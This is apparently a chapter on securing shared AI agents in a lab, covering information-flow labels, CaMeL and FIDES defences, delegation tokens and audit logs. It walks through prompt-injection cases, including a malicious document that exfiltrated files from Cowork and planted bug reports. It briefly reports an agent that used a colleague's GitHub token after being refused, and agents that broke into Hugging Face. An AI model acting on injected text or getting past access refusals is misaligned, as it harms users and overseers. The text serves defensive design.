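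The lab's agent breaks the first rule by design, because people want it to remember. The second rule applies to the agent's tools, because searching the web for flaws in Lind's unpublished paper would reveal those flaws to the search company. The usage log corresponds to the bill. If the agent writes its own description of each job, "rejecting Lind's paper" may appear in the log, so the harness should write the entry and include only the user, the time and the amount of computing. Bob may still notice that the server slows down when Alice's agent is busy, but hiding that is probably not worth the effort for a university lab.

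### Labels that combine

Strict confinement doesn't suit an agent that summarises several people's files, because somebody has to receive the summary. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) provides a way to determine who may receive it. Every piece of data has a security class, and rules define which classes information may flow between, and in which direction. The class of a result combines the classes of everything that affected it.

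In the lab, a class can be a label that lists the permitted readers. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels of this kind for agents at Microsoft. If two inputs have reader sets R₁ and R₂, the result has the reader set

R₁ ∩ R₂,

which contains only people in both. Suppose Alice and Carol may read Alice's file, and Bob and Carol may read Bob's. For a summary of both,

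{Alice, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol} = {Carol}.

Alice can't read the summary, even though she supplied half of the material, because it might reveal something from Bob's file. The agent may send data to a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. It could therefore send the summary to Carol's mailbox but not to the lab's mailing list.

These sets form a lattice. For any two of them, the least restrictive set that respects both is their intersection. Denning showed that a system with this structure can check operations one at a time, because a series of permitted flows can't add up to a forbidden one.

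She also distinguished explicit flows, in which a program copies data, from implicit flows, in which data affect what the program does. Suppose Bob tells the agent to book a meeting with Lind only if Alice's report is favourable. The agent copies nothing from the report, but when no meeting appears in his calendar, Bob knows the report was not favourable.

### Owners who relax their own rules

A single set of readers does not record who imposed each restriction, so it can't determine who may lift it. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, solved this by keeping a separate list of readers for each owner. The label of the summary becomes

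{Alice: Alice, Carol; Bob: Bob, Carol}.

Only people on every owner's list may read the data. Each owner can add readers to their own list, which is a form of declassification, but can't touch anyone else's:

| Change | Alice's list | Bob's list | Who may read the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alice, Carol | Bob, Carol | Carol |
| Alice adds Bob | Alice, Bob, Carol | Bob, Carol | Bob, Carol |
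| Bob adds Alice | Alice, Carol | Alice, Bob, Carol | Alice, Carol |
| Both | Alice, Bob, Carol | Alice, Bob, Carol | Alice, Bob, Carol |

If only Alice relaxes her rule, Bob can read the summary but Alice still can't. Carol can read it the whole time, but she may not release it to Alice or Bob because she is not an owner. In ordinary Unix administration, by contrast, the superuser can give anyone access to anything.

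The model determines who may release data but not whether releasing it is wise. In one of Myers and Liskov's examples, medical researchers publish statistics drawn from patients' records. The system allows this because the researchers own the results, but they have to judge whether the study has enough patients to keep individuals from being identified.

With an agent, the decision also has to come from the owner, not from text the agent has read. Otherwise, Dave could get himself onto Alice's list by posting a bug report that asks her agent to add him. Requiring a signed approval that names the summary and its new reader, like those in the ASU design, would prevent this.

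### Why labels spread

Suppose the agent has just written the summary for Carol, so its conversation has the label {Carol}. It then reads a timetable that only Alice and Bob may see. The intersection of {Carol} and {Alice, Bob} is empty, so the agent may then tell nobody anything, even how to spell a word. Researchers call this gradual tightening of restrictions label creep. It happens quickly in agents because the model receives the whole conversation at every step, and a cautious harness must treat all of it as affecting the next reply.

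In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents, without using language models, to find out how much a better layout could help. Once a simulated agent received sensitive data, everything it did for the rest of the task counted as sensitive. The researchers measured the share of tool calls this affected.

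Teams with more direct connections did better because data passed through fewer agents to get where it was needed. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor, and even the best layout left some harmless work restricted. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to relax labels.

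*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a design for running agents, cites earlier research that classifies controlled releases by what information leaves, who may release it, where and when. Alice might let an agent send the average of her measurements, but not the measurements themselves, to the lab's mailing list after her paper appears. In Agent libOS, each permission to release information works once and applies only to a particular sender, recipient, text and version of the sources. If the agent changes a sentence after Alice agrees, it needs a new permission. The system can't control what the recipient does with the text.

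The lab can avoid much of the problem by starting a new session for each task. A session that answers questions about the server and never opens private files stays labeled as readable by everyone.

### Planning without reading the data

Another way to limit label creep is to keep restricted data out of the model that decides what to do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which divides the work between two models. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails, files and other untrusted material. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

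The words "send this to Dave" in Bob's file can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model running under CaMeL resisted all 105 injection attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks. However, CaMeL's plans are programs in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some features of that language make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow.

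A fixed plan also works badly when the next step depends on what a file contains. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to handle more of these tasks. Suppose Carol asks it to summarise Alice's and Bob's results and send her the summary:

1. The tool that reads files returns Alice's text with the label {Alice, Carol} and Bob's with {Bob, Carol}.
2. Both labels are stricter than that of the conversation so far. The harness therefore stores the texts in variables and shows the planning model only the names "file 1" and "file 2".
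3. The planning model asks an isolated model without tools to summarise both. The harness stores the result as "summary 1", with the combined label {Carol}.
4. The planning model requests a message to Carol containing "summary 1".
5. The harness checks that every recipient is in the label, then inserts the text and sends the message. It would refuse to send the same text to Alice.

The planning model has read neither file, so the conversation keeps its original label and Carol can keep using it. If the planner needs information about the contents, it can send the isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. One such answer can reveal little and can hardly contain an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planner see it. If the planner reads the text directly, the conversation takes on the text's label.

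Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on all four groups of AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded, after the researchers had excluded misjudged cases, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Planner | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
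| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped every attack with either planner, so the advantage of FIDES is that fewer tasks fail, though many still did. Some failures were inevitable because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, did better, so current models would probably fail fewer tasks.

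These results give little evidence about whether FIDES can keep Alice's information from Bob. AgentDojo has only one user, whose messages FIDES treats as trusted, and the test harness hid text from the planner only if it was untrusted, not if it was confidential. FIDES also controls only explicit flows, so Bob might still learn something from which tools the agent calls, as with the missing meeting. Costa and colleagues decided against blocking implicit flows because an agent that had read a secret could then do almost nothing visible to others.

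Later systems try to make labels more practical. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that checks the audience of a tool call against the labels of the data and can also work with unlabelled tools. That would help a lab like Carol's, which is unlikely to label every tool before anyone uses the agent.

### Why the model cannot certify the separation

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a model processes a single stream of text that may combine information from many sources. If one model reads both Alice's and Bob's text, any part of its reply to Bob may therefore depend on Alice's. Using one model for both users would be simpler, but asking it to confirm that its reply to Bob contains nothing of Alice's would not guarantee that.

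The model would base its assurance on the same mixed input as the reply. The misjudgement that put Alice's information into the reply could also lead the model to declare the reply safe, and Bob could include text in his request that encourages this. The harness has a record of which files and notes it put into the input, so it can use that record to label the reply without asking the model.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents 265 workplace scenarios in which an agent must complete a task for a team without using information inappropriate for the task. When one agent held everyone's information and had strong instructions to protect privacy, eight recent models passed on between 19% and 50% of the inappropriate details.

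The models were good at leaving out irrelevant information. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task. But it disclosed 36% of private details attached to useful facts, such as the medical reason for someone's absence, and 43% of facts that only looked relevant to the decision. Alice's view of Lind's statistics looks relevant to Bob's grant application, so it is the kind of detail a model tends to include.

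A second model can filter the first one's output. The best filter that Gupta and colleagues tried reduced inappropriate details from about 25% to 6%, but the agent then gathered only 78% of the facts it needed, down from 97%. Another method estimates which inputs influenced each tool call, so that the harness can drop the labels of the other inputs. *Sightline* (2026) reports that this removed half of the label creep in one agent but missed a real influence in 3.9% of test episodes. These tools help catch mistakes and reduce needless restrictions, but the lab should protect a password or a referee report by never putting the text into Bob's session.

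### One agent each or one for everybody

Giving each person a separate agent, with its own memory and access only to that person's data, follows the same principle. Gupta and colleagues compared one shared agent with a team of personal agents that could send each other messages. These are the percentages for the shared agent and then for the personal agents:

| Model | Inappropriate details passed on | Needed facts gathered | Tasks completed correctly |
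|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3 → 11.4 | 98.7 → 67.5 | 83.3 → 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8 → 9.2 | 97.0 → 53.9 | 73.7 → 59.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3 → 11.9 | 90.6 → 69.4 | 76.3 → 41.9 |

Personal agents leaked less, partly because they shared less of everything. But with these three models, 10% to 13% of the details that a colleague was not supposed to see still reached that colleague's agent in a message. Alice's agent can describe her files to Bob's agent even when separate accounts prevent his agent from opening them.

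Memory made the trade-off sharper. When the researchers gave personal agents running GPT-5.6 Sol both a private and a shared memory, the agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. But exposure of information to the wrong users rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. The agents sent fewer inappropriate details in messages but left more information in the shared memory.

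These scenarios use invented people and data, and language models did most of the scoring. Everyone in them cooperates, so a hostile colleague would probably learn more about other users than these results suggest.

Commercial services already separate customers by giving each session its own environment. When Claude runs code on claude.ai, Anthropic puts the code in a temporary container on its servers, partly to protect customers from one another. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine has access only to the folders the user selects, and the user's credentials stay outside it.

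Even so, an outside researcher found a way to get files out of Cowork. The virtual machine needed access to Anthropic's service. A malicious document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for that service, and Claude used the key to upload other files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on its approved list. In Lampson's terms, the data left through a legitimate channel. Anthropic's filter now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

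Separate instances can also pass information to one another through anything they share. Gregory and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels when they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenClaw advises running one isolated gateway for each tenant, meaning each customer or group, but this doesn't settle whether the tenant is the lab or each of its members. Separate gateways for Alice and Bob would keep their transcripts apart, but Carol would have to maintain both, and neither agent would learn from the other's work.

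### The case for sharing

Keeping memories separate can be a serious drawback when users need the same information. If Alice finds that a sensor gives false readings in the afternoon, Bob's agent needs that information before it analyses his data. With separate memories, it will treat those readings as correct unless someone remembers to tell him. *AIM* cites earlier research in which a shared pool of memories helped agents answer questions. People who can't share through an agent may also paste whole transcripts into a group chat, where nothing controls who reads them.

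The lab could keep sessions and memories private by default and add a shared notebook. When Alice's agent learns about the sensor, the harness would show her the exact wording and audience of a proposed note and publish it only if she agrees. If the note also drew on Bob's files, he would have to agree too. The harness would store each note's owner, source and date. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest recording such origins and rechecking old information before using it for someone else. If Alice had noted that "last year" means the past twelve months, Bob's agent could then see that this was her convention and ask Bob what he means by it.

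Approval requests would stop protecting users' information if there were too many of them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Labels can reduce the number of requests, because a note drawn only from files that the whole lab can already read needs nobody's approval.

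## Passing authority to an agent and recording who asked

Suppose Bob keeps calibration files in a directory on the lab server and lets Alice change them because she knows which sensor readings are reliable. He may trust her agent less and want to let it only read them. If the agent runs under Alice's account, he can't set that rule, because the kernel checks the same user ID for both. He also can't tell whether Alice or her agent overwrote a file by mistake.

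The system that checks rights therefore needs to distinguish an agent acting as Alice from one acting for Alice. Computer scientists worked out this distinction in the early 1990s for programs that passed requests from one machine to another.

### A calculus of who speaks for whom

On a single machine, the operating system knows which account is responsible for each process. A server that receives a request over a network knows only the channel it arrived on, such as an encrypted connection, and has to work out who is behind it. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, devised a formal calculus for this. It counts machines, programs and channels as principals, as well as people. These are its main forms:

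| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A says s | A makes the statement s, such as a request to write a file |
| A speaks for B | If A says something, others may treat B as having said it |
| A quoting B | A says that B says something, but A could be mistaken or lying |
| A and B | Both say it |
| A as R | A acts in the role R, with limited authority |
| A for B | A acts on behalf of B, who has delegated the right to do so |

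Under the handoff rule, a program speaks for Alice if she says it does. People can hand over only their own authority this way.

Alice's agent now asks to write to Bob's directory. The entry that Bob's access list needs depends on how the agent makes the request:

| Form of the request | Entry Bob needs | What the entry allows |
|---|---|---|
| As Alice | Alice | Alice and her agent can both write, and Bob can't tell them apart |
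| In the agent's own name | Agent | The agent can write no matter who asked it to |
| Quoting Alice | Agent quoting Alice | The agent can write whenever it claims that Alice asked |
| In a role | Alice as Assistant | The agent can write if Alice has let it use this role, and so can Alice |
| On Alice's behalf | Agent for Alice | The agent can write while Alice's delegation lasts |
| Together with Alice | Alice and Agent | The agent can write only if Alice makes the same request |

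Bob can get the rule he wants with two entries, one that lets "Alice" read and write and one that lets "Agent for Alice" only read. A request from "Agent for Alice" does not count as one from Alice, and Alice alone can't make a request as "Agent for Alice".

The delegation itself takes a statement from each side:

1. Alice says that "Agent quoting Alice" speaks for "Agent for Alice".
2. The agent accepts by saying the same thing while quoting Alice.
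3. By a rule of the calculus, Alice and "Agent quoting Alice" together speak for "Agent for Alice". Both have now made the statement, so the handoff rule makes it valid.
4. The agent sends its request, quoting Alice. The server concludes that "Agent for Alice" made it and looks for that entry in Bob's list.

The agent has to accept the delegation because a delegated request also carries the agent's own authority, which it should not lend by accident. It also has to quote Alice explicitly in each request. An agent that serves both Alice and Bob can therefore specify whose authority it is using, which Hardy's compiler at Tymshare originally could not do.

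Lampson and colleagues gave delegations a short life, typically 30 minutes, after which the program had to ask for a renewal. When a user logged out, the workstation erased a key it needed for renewals, so it could not act for her much longer. They had not worked out how to handle jobs that continue after logout, but they suggested a separate service that would renew a user's delegations in her absence. An agent that works overnight would need something similar.

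*Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes an implementation that gives applications a notion of identity with roles and delegations. Fifty researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation used the system by default, although its access lists could not yet contain compound entries such as "Agent for Alice".

### Impersonation in Windows and Kerberos

Windows took a different approach, in which a server temporarily takes on the identity of the client that called it. The client can limit this. Microsoft's *SECURITY_IMPERSONATION_LEVEL enumeration (winnt.h)* defines four levels:

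| Level | What a server can do with Alice's identity |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | Neither learn who she is nor act as her |
| Identification | Learn who she is and check her rights, but not act as her |
| Impersonation | Act as her on its own machine |
| Delegation | Act as her on other machines too |

The word "delegation" is misleading here. According to Microsoft's *Client Impersonation*, a second server can't tell the first server's requests from the client's own, so in the calculus this is acting as Alice. When the client and the service are on the same machine, the service can also act as the client on one remote machine, even if the client allowed only the impersonation level. Alice might therefore let an agent service on a terminal server act as her locally and find that it can also reach the lab's file server as her.

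Windows networks use Kerberos, in which a central server issues tickets that prove a user's identity to services on other machines. In Windows 2000, a service that administrators trusted for delegation could get tickets in a user's name for any other service. Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 Kerberos Extensions* calls this too risky for administrators to enable, because they had no way to exclude servers they did not trust. Windows Server 2003 lets administrators list the services that each service may contact in a user's name, and the central server checks this list before issuing a ticket.

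A later form of constrained delegation lets the owner of a service decide which other services may present users' identities to it, as Red Hat's *Using resource-based constrained delegation in IdM* explains. Microsoft's *Kerberos Constrained Delegation Overview* describes the same control for servers in different domains, which are separately administered parts of a network. If Bob ran the file server, he could refuse an agent service that Carol had approved for other purposes.

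Windows Server 2003 also lets a service get a ticket for a user who has not logged in through Kerberos and has supplied no credential. A domain administrator can allow the service to use these tickets to contact other services. This would suit an agent that people reach through a chat service, but the ticket would not be evidence that Alice took part. Administrators can exclude sensitive accounts from delegation, and Carol's administrator account should be one of them.

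Kerberos can also record the services a delegation has passed through, in an optional part of the ticket described in Microsoft's *S4U_DELEGATION_INFO and Constrained Delegation*. If Alice's request goes through services A, B and C to reach D, the ticket for D names her as the client and lists A, B and C. The list is mainly for auditing.

### A token that names the agent

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a person without knowing their password. The application presents a token issued by an authorisation server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. The new token identifies only the user if the program is impersonating them, but under delegation it also identifies the acting program, in a field called "act".

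To get a delegation token, the agent sends the authorisation server one token that represents Alice and another that represents itself. Alice's token may contain a "may_act" field naming the agent, which the server can use to check that the agent is allowed to act for her.

Suppose Bob has agreed to let Alice's agent correct some of his calibration files. At noon, the agent gets this token:

```
{
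  "iss": "lab-login",
  "aud": "lab-files",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "alice-agent" },
  "scope": "calibration:read calibration:write",
  "exp": 1796473800
}
```

The authorisation server, "lab-login", issued this token for use at the file server, "lab-files". The main "sub" field names Alice, and "act" names the agent using her rights. The scope lists what the agent may do, and "exp" gives the expiry time, 12:30, as a number of seconds since the start of 1970. Without the "act" field, this would be an impersonation token.

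The agent then starts a sub-agent to look for errors in the corrected files. The sub-agent trades the token for one of its own:

```
{
  "iss": "lab-login",
  "aud": "lab-files",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "checker",
    "act": { "sub": "alice-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "calibration:read",
  "exp": 1796472600
}
```

The outer "act" field names the program now acting, and the inner one names the agent that acted before it. The standard requires services to treat earlier actors as information only and ignore them when deciding on access. If Bob distrusts alice-agent but not the checker, the file server can't use the inner field to refuse the request. The calculus is stricter because the checker's request would come from "Checker for Agent for Alice", which an entry for "Agent for Alice" would not cover. Bob would have more control, but he would need a separate entry for every chain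 of agents he wanted to allow.

### Fewer rights at each step

The checker's token allows only reading and expires at 12:10, twenty minutes before the agent's. Each exchange should reduce rights in this way, so that a sub-agent never gets more than its parent has or its own job needs. Jones and colleagues recommend limited scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but leave the limits to whoever runs the authorisation server.

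Requesting access to several services at once can undermine these limits. If an agent lists two scopes and two services in one token request, it requests both scopes at both services. An agent that has to read from the lab's archive and write to the file server would then also be requesting the right to write to the archive. Using a separate token for each service avoids this.

Suppose Carol disables Alice's account at 12:05, while the agent is halfway through the files. The authorisation server should then refuse to issue new tokens in Alice's name. But if the file server checks only a token's signature, scope and expiry time, the checker can still read until 12:10 and the agent can still write until 12:30. An exchange does not link the new token to the old one, so revoking Alice's original token does not by default revoke the two made from it.

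The file server could check a token with the authorisation server each time an agent uses it. That would stop both agents almost immediately, but every request would take longer and would fail whenever the authorisation server was down. Shorter token lifetimes are a compromise, because they limit the delay in stopping the agents and don't require a check for every request.

Bob can revoke the agent's access faster if the file server checks his access list on each request. Once he removes the agent from the list, its next request fails even though its token is still valid. An agent working directly on the lab server may keep its access longer, because Linux normally checks permission when a process opens a file. If the agent already has the file open for writing, it can keep writing until it closes the file.

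The harness should end the job after such a refusal, record which files the agent has already changed, and tell Carol. It should not let the model find another way in, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with a colleague's GitHub token.

### Proposals for agents

Kerberos delegation is an established part of Windows networks, and token exchange is a published internet standard at the "proposed" stage. Several groups are now trying to adapt such tools to agents.

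A 2025 research proposal by Tobin South and colleagues would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with credentials that identify the user, the agent and the limits of the delegation. They also suggested translating permissions stated in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce, though the translation could misstate what the user meant. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a white paper on agent identity. It recommends explicit delegation over letting agents impersonate users, but the recommendation is not binding on services.

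The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has received several drafts on agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards do not represent the acting party consistently across kinds of token, or indicate what type of actor it is. One service might therefore recognise "alice-agent" as an AI agent while another does not. The draft is one person's proposal from April 2026, and that version was due to expire on 1 November. The US standards agency NIST also started an initiative on standards for AI agents in 2026, whose subjects include identity and authorisation.

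Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an identity with four parts: a cryptographic key, a digest of the agent's model and configuration, measurements of its behaviour, and a delegation from a human owner. An agent may take an action at time t only if

owned ∧ delegated ∧ (start ≤ t ≤ end) ∧ ¬revoked.

The person must own the agent and have delegated this permission to it, and the delegation must be within its agreed period and not have been revoked. Ramil and colleagues keep the records on a blockchain because they assume the parties have no registrar whom everyone trusts. The lab has such a registrar in Carol, so an ordinary authorisation server could check the same four conditions.

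Their behaviour measurements, such as response time and how often the agent refuses requests, are meant to reveal when someone has secretly replaced the model. They proved that this works if the replacement changes at least one measurement by more than a set tolerance, but a replacement that stays within every tolerance goes unnoticed. The digest doesn't help then, because it comes from the original model and nobody can recompute it from the running one.

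### A valid token for an unwanted action

None of these designs shows that the user wanted a particular action. In an example from Ramil and colleagues, Alice lets an agent make trades of up to $50,000. If injected text leads the agent to attempt a bad $40,000 trade, all four conditions hold and the trade goes through.

The same can happen with the lab's tokens. Dave posts a bug report falsely claiming that a sensor's calibration is wrong, and Alice's agent changes Bob's file to match. The token names the right user, agent and service, its scope includes writing, and it has not expired, so the file server accepts the change.

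In Lampson and colleagues' calculus, "Alice says s" means that others may proceed as though Alice had uttered s, even if she is absent and has never seen it. That was a reasonable assumption for the programs of 1992, but an agent chooses its actions partly based on other people's text, so her delegation to an agent is much weaker evidence of what she wants.

Narrow scopes limit what an unwanted action can affect. For a few serious actions, the lab can also require a signed approval of the exact action, which is the "Alice and Agent" form in Bob's list. Requiring one before every write would be impractical, so most of the agent's actions will be authorized only by the general delegation.

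### Agents that belong to different people

Tokens also don't settle what happens when Alice's and Bob's agents both have the right to change the same code. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, argue that the two main protocols for connecting agents, one for calling tools and one for delegating tasks, assume that a single principal controls every agent. Under MPAC's stricter rules, each agent must announce which files it plans to change before it starts. A coordinator reports any overlap, and a person can settle disputes that the agents can't. Each change includes a digest of the files as the agent found them, so the coordinator rejects a change from Bob's agent if Alice's agent has altered those files in the meantime.

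In one test, three agents reviewed a proposed code change in 27 seconds with MPAC and 132 seconds without it. This was a single run, and the agents without MPAC had to take turns, so much of the gain may come from working in parallel. MPAC is still a draft and assumes a well-behaved coordinator. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks a way to establish trust in identities across organisations.

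### The login identity in Linux audit records

If an unwanted action gets past these checks, the lab needs to find out who asked for it. The Linux audit system can record events such as the deletion of a file. When someone logs in, the system attaches a login ID to the session, and every process started from that session inherits it. The login ID stays the same when a process switches to another user ID. If Carol logs in, becomes the superuser and deletes a file, the record shows both the superuser's user ID, 0, and Carol's login ID.

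What the record shows about an agent depends on how it started:

| How the agent runs | User ID in the record | Login ID in the record |
|---|---|---|
| From Alice's session, under her account | Alice | Alice |
| From Alice's session, under a separate account | alice-agent | Alice |
| As a shared service that starts with the server | lab-agent | None |

The separate account gives the best record because it names both the agent and the person, much like "Agent for Alice". With a shared service, Alice's and Bob's requests look the same. Once the harness has identified the requester, a launcher that starts a new process for each request could distinguish them by setting the login ID, as login programs do. Carol would also need to configure the system so that other programs can't change the login ID later.

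### What an agent's log should contain

Audit records show what a process did but not why. The lab's harness can add the rest. Suppose Alice asks the shared agent to remove unused files from the lab's code repository, and the agent deletes a calibration file that Bob still needs:

| Field | Entry | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Alice | Her verified chat account |
| Approver | None | The approval gateway |
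| Agent | Lab agent, session 81, with the versions of the model and harness | The harness |
| Account used | lab-agent | The kernel |
| Action | Delete sensor-3.csv and commit the change | The tool call, before it runs |
| Text in the model's input | Alice's request, the list of files and Dave's bug report | The harness's record of what it sent to the model |

The last field lists everything in the model's context, because the harness can't determine which passage led to the deletion. Any explanation from the model would itself be generated text, so the log should store it separately and label it as the model's own account.

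Lampson and colleagues' system produces a formal proof for every access decision, which the server can also store in the audit trail. The proof would show, for instance, that the server accepted a request because Alice had delegated to the agent and Bob's list contained "Agent for Alice". This would explain why the agent was able to delete the file, but not what led the model to delete it.

The agent's account should not have permission to change old log entries. Carol could still alter them as superuser, so the harness should also send a copy to a machine that someone else administers. This also protects Carol, because nobody could then reasonably accuse her of editing the log.

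### Three records of one deletion

Bob notices that his file is missing. If he has only the shared account's audit records, he can learn that lab-agent deleted it but not who asked it to, because those records list lab-agent for everything the agent does.

The repository may also hold a signed commit, a recorded change with a cryptographic signature. Whoever creates a commit can enter any name as its author. The signature is stronger evidence because it shows that these exact contents were signed with a particular key. But if the agent can use Alice's key, the signature points to her even if she never saw the deletion. If the agent has its own key, the signature identifies the agent but not the person who made the request.

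| Question | Shared account | Signed commit | Agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carried out the deletion? | lab-agent | Whoever could use the key | The lab agent, in session 81 |
| Who asked for it? | Not recorded | Not recorded reliably | Alice |
| Did anyone approve it? | Not recorded | Not recorded | No |
| What might have prompted it? | Not recorded | Only the agent's commit message | Alice's request or Dave's bug report |
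| Can someone alter the record unnoticed? | Yes, as superuser | Not without the key | Not if a copy is elsewhere |

Bob can see from the log that Alice asked for a general tidy-up, that Dave's report had described sensor-3.csv as unused, and that nobody checked the deletion. The lab might then require approval before the agent deletes files. With the other two records, Bob might blame Alice for a deletion she didn't choose, or Carol for an agent she only set up. Computing centres that hold account holders responsible for their agents face the same problem.

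The log covers only actions that go through the harness. If the agent starts a script that deletes files an hour later, the harness records only the start of the script, and the lab needs the kernel's audit records to connect the deletion to the script. Both records should therefore include the process number and the time.

### Privacy and the log

A log of everything the model read can become the most sensitive file on the server. If Alice's agent has opened a referee report, anyone who can read the log can read the report. The log can also reveal when people work and what they ask for help with.

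Tokens raise a smaller version of the problem, because every service that receives one can see from its nested "act" fields which agents Alice used. Jones and colleagues advise including only the information a service needs, and note that a token can sometimes use a pseudonym for the user.

The lab can divide the log in two. The main log would record the requester, approver, agent, account and action, and Carol and the owners of affected files could read it. The text would stay in Alice's private store, with only a digest of it in the main log. If Bob disputes a deletion, Alice can release the relevant text, and Bob can check it against the digest to see whether she has changed it. For short or predictable text, the harness should mix a secret random value into the digest so that Bob can't discover the text by testing guesses.

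Under this arrangement, Alice can withhold or delete the evidence. The lab could give a second copy to someone outside the group, who would open it only under agreed conditions, such as the loss of another person's data. The lab also has to decide how long to keep the text. If it deletes the text after three months and Bob notices the missing file after four, he can still learn from the log that Alice made the request, but not that Dave's report may have misled the agent.
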